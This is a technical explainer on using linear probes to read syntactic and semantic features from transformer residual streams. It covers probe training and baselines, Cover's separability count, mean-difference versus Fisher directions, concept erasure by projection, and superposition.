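# Linear Probes and the Separability of Syntactic and Semantic Features in Transformer Residual Streams

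## How does a linear probe read a transformer's residual stream?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether those activations predict some property of the input. In work on language models, the property is often linguistic, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a film review is favourable. Training updates the classifier and leaves the network unchanged. The classifier's accuracy on new examples then measures how much information about the property the activations contain.

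### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. The model looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention block carries information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for a verb can come to hold information about its subject. The MLP passes each token's vector separately through a wide bank of nonlinear units.

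Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Write $x_l$ for one token's vector on entering layer $l$, $a_l$ for what the attention block adds at that token and $m_l$ for what the MLP adds. Then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l .$$

This running vector is the residual stream. Applying the rule over and over from the embedding $x_0$ gives the stream at any depth $L$ as a plain sum:

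$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l).$$

After the last layer, an output map called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores give the model's prediction.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the blocks pass information to one another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head, one of several units that run in parallel inside an attention block, works with a far smaller subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. What a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it.

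The additive form matters for probing because any linear measurement of a sum is itself a sum. If a probe scores a token by the dot product of a weight vector $w$ with the stream, then

$$w\cdot x_L = w\cdot x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (w\cdot a_l + w\cdot m_l),$$

so the score for "plural" at a noun divides exactly into a part from the noun's embedding and a part from each block since. (BERT, an older transformer that appears often below, normalises the vector after every addition, and there the sum holds only up to a rescaling and shift at each step.)

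A second property of the stream is that it has no privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues put it. Blocks read from and write to the stream only through matrices, so rotating the whole space, and every matrix to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is thus no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 312, to represent plural number. A probe is trained to find a direction, which may involve all the coordinates.

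### Why the reader is linear

Every component that reads the residual stream first multiplies the stream's vector $x$ by a matrix. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how an attention head computes its queries, keys and values as $W_Q x$, $W_K x$ and $W_V x$. These vectors determine where the head attends and what it copies. An MLP computes $W_1 x + b_1$ before it applies any nonlinear function. Each row of these matrices forms a dot product with $x$, as a linear probe does with its weight vector $w$. If a probe can tell plural from singular, a single unit in the next MLP could use the same weights to make the same distinction.

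The output layer is even more like a linear probe. Suppose a GPT-style model, which predicts each token from those before it, must continue "The boy" with either "goes" or "go". Each word's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final normalised stream $x$, so the two scores differ by $(u_{\text{goes}} - u_{\text{go}})\cdot x$. The model's choice between the singular and plural verb therefore depends on a linear function of $x$, with weights learned in training.

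Normalisation complicates this a little. Before a block reads the stream, most current models divide the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiply each coordinate by a fixed gain. Older models such as GPT-2 also subtract the mean of the coordinates before dividing, and add a fixed shift after applying the gain. Apart from the division and the fixed shift, these steps are linear, and the division scales each token's vector by a single positive number. A linear reading of the normalised stream therefore equals a linear reading of the raw stream, rescaled by an amount that varies from token to token, plus a constant where the model adds a shift. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed part into the neighbouring matrices and leave the scale factor aside.

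The argument makes a linear probe a natural choice, but the probe would miss any property that no single direction carries. The model could still rely on such a property, because an MLP can recover it by combining many dot products through its nonlinear units.

### Syntactic and semantic features

For probing, a feature is a property of the input that the model's activations may encode. Barez and colleagues define it more strictly, as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. The looser definition is useful when the causal effect is in dispute, because it does not assume one.

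*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example sentence "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". Its syntactic features concern the form of the words and how they fit together. For example, "boy" is the subject of "goes", "keys" is the object of "holds", and the clause "that holds the keys" sits inside the larger noun phrase. Its semantic features concern what the sentence is about, such as the fact that a boy is a living being and keys are not, that the boy is holding the keys, and that nothing in the sentence is praise or blame. The two kinds of features can vary fairly independently. "The girl that drops the coins walks to the shops" keeps the structure and changes most of the meaning, while "The keys are in the hand of the boy who goes to the movies" makes "keys" a subject but describes much the same scene.

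Some features, such as grammatical number, fall on the border between syntax and semantics. The plural ending of "keys" determines which verb form can follow it as a subject, and it also means that there is more than one key. Lasri and colleagues call number morpho-syntactic. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) classified it as semantic in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, reasoning that a model which treats words as unanalysed units must get number from what the sentence denotes. They acknowledged that the boundary was "somewhat arbitrary".

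The contrast is easier to see when comparing a word's inflection with its dictionary form. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the words "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped" as an example. A model could place "walk" near "walked" because they share a meaning, or "walked" near "jumped" because they share an inflection. It could also do both along different directions, since a space of several hundred dimensions has enough room.

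### The procedure, with one worked example

To train a probe that predicts from a noun's vector whether the noun is singular or plural, a researcher first needs sentences in which every noun is labelled. Lasri and colleagues used an existing set of Wikipedia sentences that marks the position and number of subjects and verbs. Li and Subramani used the Universal Dependencies treebanks, collections of text with a grammatical annotation for every word. Conneau and colleagues labelled their sentences with an automatic parser, which takes less work but introduces errors. When one of them checked the number of the subject in 200 test sentences, the parser's label was right in 88% of them. A probe that scores much higher than the accuracy of its labels may be reproducing the labeller's mistakes.

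The researcher then runs the model on each sentence with its weights frozen and records the residual stream at every layer. Freezing the weights keeps the model unchanged, so the probe measures what it already encodes. If training the probe also changed the model's weights, the activations would shift towards encoding number, whether or not they had encoded it before.

The researcher then decides which token's vector to use. The obvious choice for reading the number of "keys" is the vector at "keys" itself, but probing a different token answers a different question. Lasri and colleagues probed BERT, which was trained to predict words hidden behind a mask symbol, both at nouns and at the position of a masked verb. At the nouns, number was almost fully decodable at every layer, including the embedding. At the masked verb, the embedding held no information about number, since the mask symbol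 is the same whatever word it hides, but the information built up over roughly the first seven layers. The noun probe therefore detects information already present in the word's embedding, while the verb-position probe detects information that the model moved there from elsewhere in the sentence. In GPT-style models, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at "boy" in the example cannot hold anything about "goes".

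When a tokenizer splits the noun into pieces, one vector has to represent the whole word. Li and Subramani used the last piece's vector, because earlier research suggests that the meaning of the whole word is concentrated there. They also probed the outputs of the attention heads, where accuracy was lower than in the residual stream at nearly all depths.

Features of whole sentences call for pooling, that is, for turning many vectors into one. Taking the last token suits GPT-style models, where only that position can draw on the full sentence. Concatenating several vectors keeps everything apart but multiplies the number of weights the probe must fit, and with it the danger of overfitting. Another method keeps the largest value in each dimension; in the recurrent networks that Conneau and colleagues studied, it did better on most tasks than taking the last state. The most common choice is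 probably the average, and for a linear probe its effect is easy to work out:

$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot x_t .$$

The probe's score for the sentence is the mean of its scores for the tokens. If each vector held only its own word's grammatical number, a probe for the subject's number would go wrong on the sentence about the boy, because the plurals "keys" and "movies" would outweigh the singular subject. Such a probe would still often be right by luck. Conneau and colleagues found that in 75.9% of their test sentences, the subject's number was also the majority number.

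With vectors and labels in hand, the usual classifier is logistic regression. For a vector $x$ it outputs

$$p(\text{singular}\mid x) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the noun counts as singular when this exceeds one half, which happens exactly when $w\cdot x + b$ is positive. The boundary between the two answers is a flat surface, a hyperplane, at right angles to $w$. For the base version of BERT, whose stream has 768 dimensions, the whole probe is 768 weights and an offset $b$. With $y_i = 1$ for a singular noun and $0$ for a plural one, and $p_i$ for the probe's output on example $i$, fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

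$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second term, regularisation, keeps the weights small so that the probe does not fit chance patterns in the training set, which can easily happen when there are few examples and many dimensions. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Li and Subramani use a closely related method, ridge regression on the labels, which has an exact closed-form solution.

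The right strength $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations, which varies widely between models. Li and Subramani report that the largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, so the same $\lambda$ has a different effect in each. Researchers usually either standardise each coordinate first or tune $\lambda$ separately for every layer.

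Choosing $\lambda$ and the layer requires data that the probe has not trained on. BERT has thirteen places to probe, the embedding and the output of each of its twelve layers. Trying all thirteen on the test set and reporting the best score overstates the result, because some of the differences are noise. The sound practice is to split the examples three ways, fit the probe on the first part, choose the layer and $\lambda$ on the second, and use the third once for the final test. Barez and colleagues also ask for results from every layer, not just the best one, and for repeated runs with different data splits and random seeds.

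How the data are split into training and test sets matters as much as having a split. If "keys" occurs in fifty sentences and these are split at random, it will appear in both sets, and a probe can score well by learning where the vectors for "keys" lie and labeling that region "plural". To prevent the probe from succeeding by memorizing words, the researcher puts all occurrences of a word form in the same set, as Conneau and colleagues did for the words that carried the number they were testing. The probe must then label "keys" correctly after training only on other nouns, such as "dogs" and "tables". This precaution is less effective when the tokenizer separates the plural ending from the noun. If it splits rare nouns into a stem and a final "s", and the probe reads the last token, then many unseen plurals will end in a token that appeared hundreds of times in the probe's training data.

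### What a score has to beat

An accuracy of 90% means little by itself, because if nine nouns in ten are singular, a rule that always answers "singular" matches it without using any vector. A probe must at least beat this majority-class baseline. The next is a word-identity baseline, which gives each word the label it had most often in training. It is nearly perfect on words seen in training, except for nouns such as "sheep" that look the same in both numbers, but it can do no better than the majority class on unseen words. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) adds two more common comparisons: a probe on static word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context, and a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

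Conneau and colleagues report three baselines for predicting whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural: the majority class, static word vectors and untrained networks. They have no word-identity baseline, but they include a Naive Bayes classifier, which predicts from the statistics of all the words in the sentence. Their encoders were mostly recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, and the classifier on top of the sentence vectors was a small nonlinear network. Their figures are therefore more useful for understanding baselines than as evidence about linear probes on transformers.

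| Predictor of subject number | What it has to go on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | nothing | 50.0 |
| Naive Bayes (word statistics) | which words the sentence contains | 68.9 |
| Averaged static word vectors | word vectors without their order | 82.1 |
| Recurrent network, random weights | word vectors, mixed at random in order | 84.7 |
| Same network after training to translate into French | a trained sentence vector | 89.7 |

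The trained network scores almost forty points above the majority-class baseline and five points above an untrained network with the same architecture. The words that carried the label did not appear in the training data, so the Naive Bayes classifier's 68.9% came from the other words in the sentence, which tend to agree with the subject in number. Another network, trained to reproduce the output of the parser that supplied the labels, reached 94.4%, even though only 88% of the labels were correct. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned the parser's errors.

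Besides accuracy, a probe can be scored by how much uncertainty it removes, as Lasri and colleagues do. They take as a baseline the lowest average log loss possible without seeing the vector, then subtract the lowest that a linear probe can reach when it sees the vector. When singular and plural are equally common, the score can be at most one bit, and for BERT's nouns it was close to that at every layer.

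Li and Subramani found similar results for current models. Across 19 models tested on English, linear probes predicted a word's inflection, a set of categories that includes number, with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer. Since BERT's embeddings already hold a noun's number, a high score at a later layer is evidence that the model preserves this information, but only weak evidence that it computes anything. Another check, the control task, repeats the experiment with arbitrary labels to measure how much the probe can memorise.

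### A short history

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on static word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" came later, from research on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network to predict the class of the picture, which was also the network's own target. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, although the network was not trained to make its middle layers easy for a linear classifier to read. They also found that in a small untrained network,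 random layers alone cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

Work on language arrived at the same method under the name "diagnostic classifiers". In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small recurrent networks to evaluate nested sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)) and tested for two strategies the networks might use. A network might compute each bracket separately and store the result, or it might keep one running total. The two strategies produce different intermediate values after each symbol. Linear models trained on the hidden state predicted the running total far better than the values from the bracket-by-bracket strategy, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.52. Conneau and colleagues then standardized the approach for sentences by publishing ten tasks, including predicting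 sentence length, predicting parse tree depth and detecting a noun or verb that does not belong. Each task has 100,000 training sentences, divided equally among its classes.

### Present, accessible, used

People have drawn three different conclusions from a successful probe. The weakest is that the information is present, meaning that the activation and the feature are statistically related, so some procedure, however complex, could recover the feature from the activation. A held-out score above the baselines supports this conclusion. It is also hard to get wrong for a large model, because the number of a noun depends on the sentence, and Lasri and colleagues cite a proof that, under a weak assumption, a contextual model's vectors carry as much information as the sentence itself. A low score does not show that the information is absent, because the probe may have been too simple or had too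 little data. Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing.

A stronger conclusion is that the information is linearly accessible, meaning that a single weighted sum recovers it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw code of the image file. The code holds at least as much information, but a person in danger from the lion could use only the photograph. Similarly, processing can lose information about the input but never add it, yet probes can improve with depth because processing can rearrange the information into a form that a simple probe can use. A linear probe directly measures linear accessibility for a particular layer, token position and dataset.

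The strongest conclusion one might draw from a successful probe is that the model uses the decoded information. Hupkes and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion when they inferred their network's strategy from what a linear model could decode. They chose a linear model so that it would only read out what was already there, and warned that a more complex classifier might infer features the network does not use. But even a linear probe can decode information that the model does not use. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained in separate steps, and that the probe's training does not involve the model's original task. An early layer may write grammatical number to a direction that no later block reads, or the direction may encode some other property that correlates with number.

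Lasri and colleagues note that a model cannot use grammatical number if no method could extract it from the model's activations, but that a probe may extract number even when the model does not use it. A failed linear probe does not prove that the model does not use number, because another method might still extract it. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing number from the vector at "boy" during a run and checking whether the model still assigns a higher probability to "goes" than to "go".

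## What makes a feature linearly separable?

A linear probe divides activation space with a hyperplane, so it can read a feature only if the feature's classes lie mostly on different sides of some hyperplane. People often call any feature that a probe predicts well "linearly separable", but in geometry the term requires a hyperplane that separates the classes completely. A probe can also separate its training data without having found the feature.

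### Separable and decodable

Take two sets of vectors in $d$ dimensions, such as the residual stream at every singular noun in a text and at every plural noun. The sets are linearly separable if there are weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$w\cdot x+b>0 \ \text{ for every singular } x, \qquad w\cdot x+b<0 \ \text{ for every plural } x.$$

A single exception breaks linear separability. For example, static word embeddings give "sheep" the same vector whether it is singular or plural, so no hyperplane can separate the two uses.

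A feature is linearly decodable if a linear probe's expected score on new examples beats a stated baseline, even if the probe makes some errors. If the singular and plural vectors overlap a little and the probe labels 95% of new nouns correctly, grammatical number is decodable but not linearly separable. If one hyperplane divided all the singular vectors the model could ever produce from all the plural ones, number would be both. But researchers only have finite samples, and a finite sample can be separable even when the feature is not decodable.

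Some arrangements defeat every hyperplane. The standard case is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose that a model stores the number of a sentence's subject in one coordinate, $s$, and the number of its verb in another, $v$, with 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The sentence has an agreement error when $s$ and $v$ differ. Errors therefore lie at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and correct sentences at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A hyperplane with the errors on its positive side would need

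$$w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad b<0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b<0 .$$

Adding the two conditions for errors gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, while adding the two for correct sentences gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$. These inequalities cannot both hold. A linear probe could therefore read the subject's number and the verb's number perfectly from these vectors, but it could not separate sentences in which the two agree from sentences in which they do not.

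The model's next MLP could make agreement errors linearly separable, without adding any information, by using two ReLU units. The sum $\max(0,s-v)+\max(0,v-s)$ equals 1 when the subject and verb differ in number and 0 when they match. If the MLP writes this sum to a third direction, a probe placed after the MLP can read agreement errors from that direction alone.

### Why separating the training data proves nothing

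A linear probe cannot separate the two XOR classes because their four points lie in a plane. As *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) points out, a linear inequality can separate almost any set of points once the space has enough dimensions. Moving one of the four XOR points out of the plane makes the classes linearly separable.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how often this happens. There are $2^N$ ways to sort $N$ points into two classes. Suppose the points are in general position, which here means that no $d+1$ of them lie on one hyperplane. Then the number of labellings that some hyperplane separates is

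$$S(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

wherever the points happen to be. The underlying geometry is much older. Cover and Efron trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved the cases of two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who later extended the result to any number.

The proof adds one point at a time. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version for hyperplanes through the origin, and Cover handles the offset by adding a coordinate fixed at 1 to every vector, which turns $b$ into one more weight. Take a separable labelling of the first $N$ points and add a new point. If some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the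 labellings that count twice number $S(N,d-1)$. Hence

$$S(N+1,d)=S(N,d)+S(N,d-1),$$

and repeating the step leads to the sum above. For four points in a plane the formula gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 labellings. With the points at the corners of a square, the two missing ones are XOR and its reverse.

If $N$ is at most $d+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and $S(N,d)=2^N$, so a hyperplane can separate any labelling. At $N=2(d+1)$, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) calls this point the separability threshold. When $d$ is large, the fraction of separable labellings falls abruptly near this threshold.

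The residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions. If a researcher recorded it at 4,097 nouns and labelled each noun by coin toss, a linear probe could fit the labels without error, provided the vectors were in general position. A probe could also fit more than 98% of the possible labellings of 8,000 nouns and half of those of 8,194, but only about 1% of those of 8,400. Perfect training accuracy on a few thousand examples is therefore no evidence that the labels are related to the activations. On 100,000 examples it would be strong evidence, because coin-toss labels would almost certainly not be separable.

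Probing studies often fall far below the threshold. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether small probe training sets were separable, using 28 layers for each of six datasets that covered features such as sarcasm and hate speech. A linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. The fitting procedure did not always converge, so some of the other 16 may also have been separable.

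Separating the training set also doesn't determine the label of a new example. With at most 4,096 training nouns in 4,096 dimensions, any labelling of the training nouns plus a new one is separable, so one separating hyperplane labels the new noun singular and another labels it plural, even if every training label is correct. Cover called such a new point ambiguous and calculated how common ambiguity is when the training labels are chosen at random from the separable labellings. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the training set has about $2d$ examples. Beyond that, the ambiguous share is about $d/(N-d)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, so a third of new points are still ambiguous at $N=4d$.

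Probes do generalise in practice, and Cover named two reasons that his count leaves out: real examples tend to cluster by class, and training methods tend to place the hyperplane midway between the clusters. To see what happens without clustering, suppose each sentence's vector in the agreement example holds $s$ and $v$ in two coordinates and random noise unrelated to agreement in the other 4,094. The noise puts the vectors in general position, so a probe could separate 4,000 training sentences without error, but it would do about as well as guessing on new sentences.

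### When no linear predictor beats a constant

A linear probe can generalise only if the classes differ in their mean activations, as Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE*. Their theorem applies to predictors that compute a score $w\cdot x+b$, or one such score for each class, and to losses that are convex in the scores, such as the log loss of logistic regression and the squared error. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of the two losses. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores $x$, exactly when all the classes have the same mean activation. The expected loss is taken over the whole distribution, so the theorem does not address the overfitting that Cover's count makes possible.

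One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Let $\mu_y$ be the mean activation of class $y$ and $L(z,y)$ the loss for giving score $z$ to an example of that class. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w\cdot x+b,\,y)\,\big|\,y\big]\;\ge\; L(w\cdot\mu_y+b,\,y).$$

A probe thus does no better than it would if every activation equaled its class mean. If all classes share one mean $\mu$, this substitution gives every example the same score $w\cdot\mu+b$. The resulting bound is the loss of a constant predictor, so no linear probe can do better than the best constant predictor.

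The other half shows that a probe can improve on the constant whenever the means differ. For two classes and the log loss, start from the best constant, which outputs the share $\pi$ of examples with $y=1$ as its probability for that class. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to $w$, taken at $w=0$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\pi-y)\,x]=\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_0-\mu_1).$$

Suppose a logistic probe starts at the best constant prediction, with $w = 0$. If the class means differ, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is not zero, and a small step of $w$ towards $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss. Gradient descent would therefore first move $w$ in the direction from the mean of class 0 to the mean of class 1.

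Activations can contain information about a feature even when the class means are equal. For example, one class could form a tight cluster and the other a wide shell around it, with the same centre. A probe that measured distance from the centre would tell them apart, but by the theorem a linear probe could not achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction.

The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In the agreement example, if the four cases are equally common, the errors and the correct sentences have the same mean, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The rule "error if $s+v$ exceeds one half" still labels three of the four cases correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. It mislabels only the correct sentence at $(1,1)$, which lies three times as far past the threshold as the two real errors do. Accuracy counts this as a single mistake, while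 the log loss also penalises its size. With $s+v-\tfrac12$ as the score, the average log loss is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for always predicting a probability of one half. Logistic regression would never produce the 75% rule, because its loss is lowest at $w=0$, but a threshold tuned directly for accuracy could find it.

### The difference of means and the optimal direction

If the class means differ, the simplest probe is the difference-of-means probe, which uses $\Delta\mu=\mu_1-\mu_0$ as its direction. It ignores how the activations vary within each class, which can matter a great deal.

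Consider two equally common classes in two dimensions, with means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Within each class the activations follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 between the coordinates. The within-class covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A probe with direction $w$ and its threshold halfway between the classes labels a share

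$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

of examples correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction compares the distance between the classes along $w$ with the spread within each class along $w$. For the difference of means, $w=(1,0)$, it equals 1, and the accuracy is about 84%.

The direction that maximises the fraction is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, called the Fisher discriminant. Here it is proportional to $(1,-0.8)$. The class means along it are still 1 and −1, but the variance of the score falls to $1-1.28+0.64=0.36$, so the fraction rises to $1/0.6$ and the accuracy to about 95%.

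The gain comes from the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes and so carries no information about the class on its own. When $x_2$ is high, $x_1$ is probably high as well, for reasons unrelated to the class, so subtracting $0.8\,x_2$ removes the predictable part of the noise in $x_1$. A large weight in a trained probe therefore doesn't prove that the coordinate encodes the feature.

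For normally distributed classes with the same covariance, logistic regression also finds this optimal direction, given enough data. With little data, the difference of means is easier to estimate, because in 4,096 dimensions it has only 4,096 entries, whereas the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct ones. The optimal direction also depends on the correlation staying the same. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated in new texts, accuracy would fall to about 78% for $(1,-0.8)$ but stay at 84% for the difference of means.

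Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much the adjustment for covariance is worth in real models. They used versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two features, whether an answer to a question is true and whether a review is positive. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate of $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so they added a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ and studied the directions

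$$w_\lambda\;\propto\;(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means, and a smaller one adjusts more for the covariance. Each direction's score is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a useless probe. On new examples, the best directions reached 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. In all six combinations of model and feature, the best $\lambda$ was close to the average variance per dimension, so the best probes corrected only partly for the estimated covariance.

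### Projecting a direction out

A researcher who wants to remove a feature from an activation can project out a direction. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the orthogonal projection

$$x\;\mapsto\; x-(u\cdot x)\,u$$

subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along $u$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. Doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

In the two-dimensional example, projecting out $(1,-0.8)$, the direction along which a probe best separates the classes, leaves some class information behind. Each activation keeps its component along $(0.8,1)$. The class means along this line are 0.8 and −0.8, with a within-class variance of 2.92, so a newly trained probe is still right about 68% of the time. Projecting out the difference of means, $(1,0)$, leaves only the second coordinate, and the new probe's accuracy falls to chance.

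| Direction | Accuracy of a probe along it | Best accuracy after projecting it out |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, $(1,0)$ | 84% | 50% |
| Optimal probe, $(1,-0.8)$ | 95% | 68% |

The equal-means theorem explains the result. An edit removes all the class information available to a linear probe only if it makes the class means equal, so it must remove the difference between them, $\Delta\mu$. Projecting out any other single direction leaves part of $\Delta\mu$.

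An orthogonal projection measures $x$ along a direction and subtracts along the same direction. An oblique projection uses two directions, $r$ for measuring and $t$ for subtracting:

$$x\;\mapsto\; x-(r\cdot x)\,t,\qquad\text{with } r\cdot t=1 .$$

Applying an oblique projection twice still has the same effect as applying it once. The projection makes the class means coincide whenever $t$ is parallel to $\Delta\mu$, so $r$ can be chosen freely. With $t=(1,0)$ and $r=(1,-0.8)$, it replaces $(x_1,x_2)$ with $(0.8\,x_2,\;x_2)$. The two classes become indistinguishable, as they did after the orthogonal projection onto the second coordinate, but the edit is smaller. The average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection, because the oblique projection replaces $x_1$ with its prediction from $x_2$ instead of with zero. Belrose and colleagues proved that the smallest linear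 edit that equalises the means is in general oblique, and based their erasure method, LEACE, on this result.

The oblique projection uses the optimal probe direction to measure how much of the feature is present and the difference-of-means direction to determine what to remove.

### Superposition

A language model must represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving features directions that are only approximately at right angles. As a result, features interfere with one another when a probe or a later block reads them.

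Two features are enough to show the effect. Let the model write one along a unit vector $u$ and the other along a unit vector $v$, with a cosine of 0.1 between them. When the features are present with strengths $a$ and $b$, the activation is $x=au+bv$. Reading along $u$ gives

$$u\cdot x=a+0.1\,b .$$

The reading is off by a tenth of the other feature's strength. If $a=0$ and $b=10$, it equals 1, as though the absent feature were present with strength 1. A different vector avoids the error. For $r=(u-0.1v)/0.99$,

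$$r\cdot x=\frac{a(1-0.01)+b(0.1-0.1)}{0.99}=a .$$

Because this vector is at right angles to $v$, the direction of the interfering feature, it recovers $a$ exactly. It is about six degrees from $u$, the direction along which the model writes the target feature.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set out the general case. If the model writes $m$ features with strengths $z_1,\dots,z_m$ along vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$, then reading with a vector $r_i$ gives

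$$r_i\cdot x=\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,(r_i\cdot u_j).$$

A good reading vector $r_i$ for a feature $i$ with writing vector $u_i$ has $r_i\cdot u_i$ close to 1 and $r_i\cdot u_j$ close to 0 for every other feature $j$. The writing vectors do not have to be orthogonal.

Linear probes can recover every feature exactly, as in the example with $u$ and $v$, only if there are no more features than dimensions. With more features, some interference is unavoidable, and linear reading relies on few features being active at once. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/64$. If 20 other features are active with strength 1 and random signs, the interference in a reading is typically about 0.07. If all 20 contributions have the same sign, it is about 0.31.

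A 4,096-dimensional space contains at least about 28,000 nearly orthogonal directions, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two, by the argument that Garg and colleagues use. If at most $k$ features are active at a time, on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough to read all $m$ features linearly within a fixed error. For fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Nonlinear readouts need only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, but Garg and colleagues proved that linear readouts need a factor of nearly $k^2$ in place of $k$. The same limit applies if each feature is either present or absent and the linear readout only has to separate the two cases with a threshold.

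### Reading and writing directions

Superposition is one possible explanation for the correlated noise in the earlier example. When a probe is trained on one feature, all the others add variation within its classes. Most of the variation in that example lay along $(1,1)$, as it would if the model wrote a second, strongly varying feature in that direction. The optimal probe, $(1,-0.8)$, is nearly orthogonal to $(1,1)$, just as $r$ is orthogonal to $v$. In both cases, reducing interference from the other feature makes the best direction for reading the feature of interest differ from the direction along which the model writes it.

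The difference of means, by contrast, can recover the writing direction. If the other features have the same average strength in both classes, their contributions to the two means cancel, and $\Delta\mu$ is parallel to $u$. If positive reviews also tend to be longer, however, the contributions from length do not cancel, and $\Delta\mu$ includes some of the direction for length. Multiplying the optimal probe by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations gives the direction of $\Delta\mu$, an identity Sadeghi and Becker use to relate the two. In the two-dimensional example, $\Sigma$ times $(1,-0.8)$ is $(0.36,0)$, which points from one class mean to the other.

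Garg and colleagues constructed a case in which every feature's reading direction is almost at right angles to its writing direction, yet the readings remain accurate. All the writing vectors share one large component and all the reading vectors share another, but these two components barely overlap, so they contribute almost nothing to any reading. Such arrangements need long vectors because, if $r\cdot u=1$, the cosine between $r$ and $u$ is 1 divided by the product of their lengths, which is small only if that product is large.

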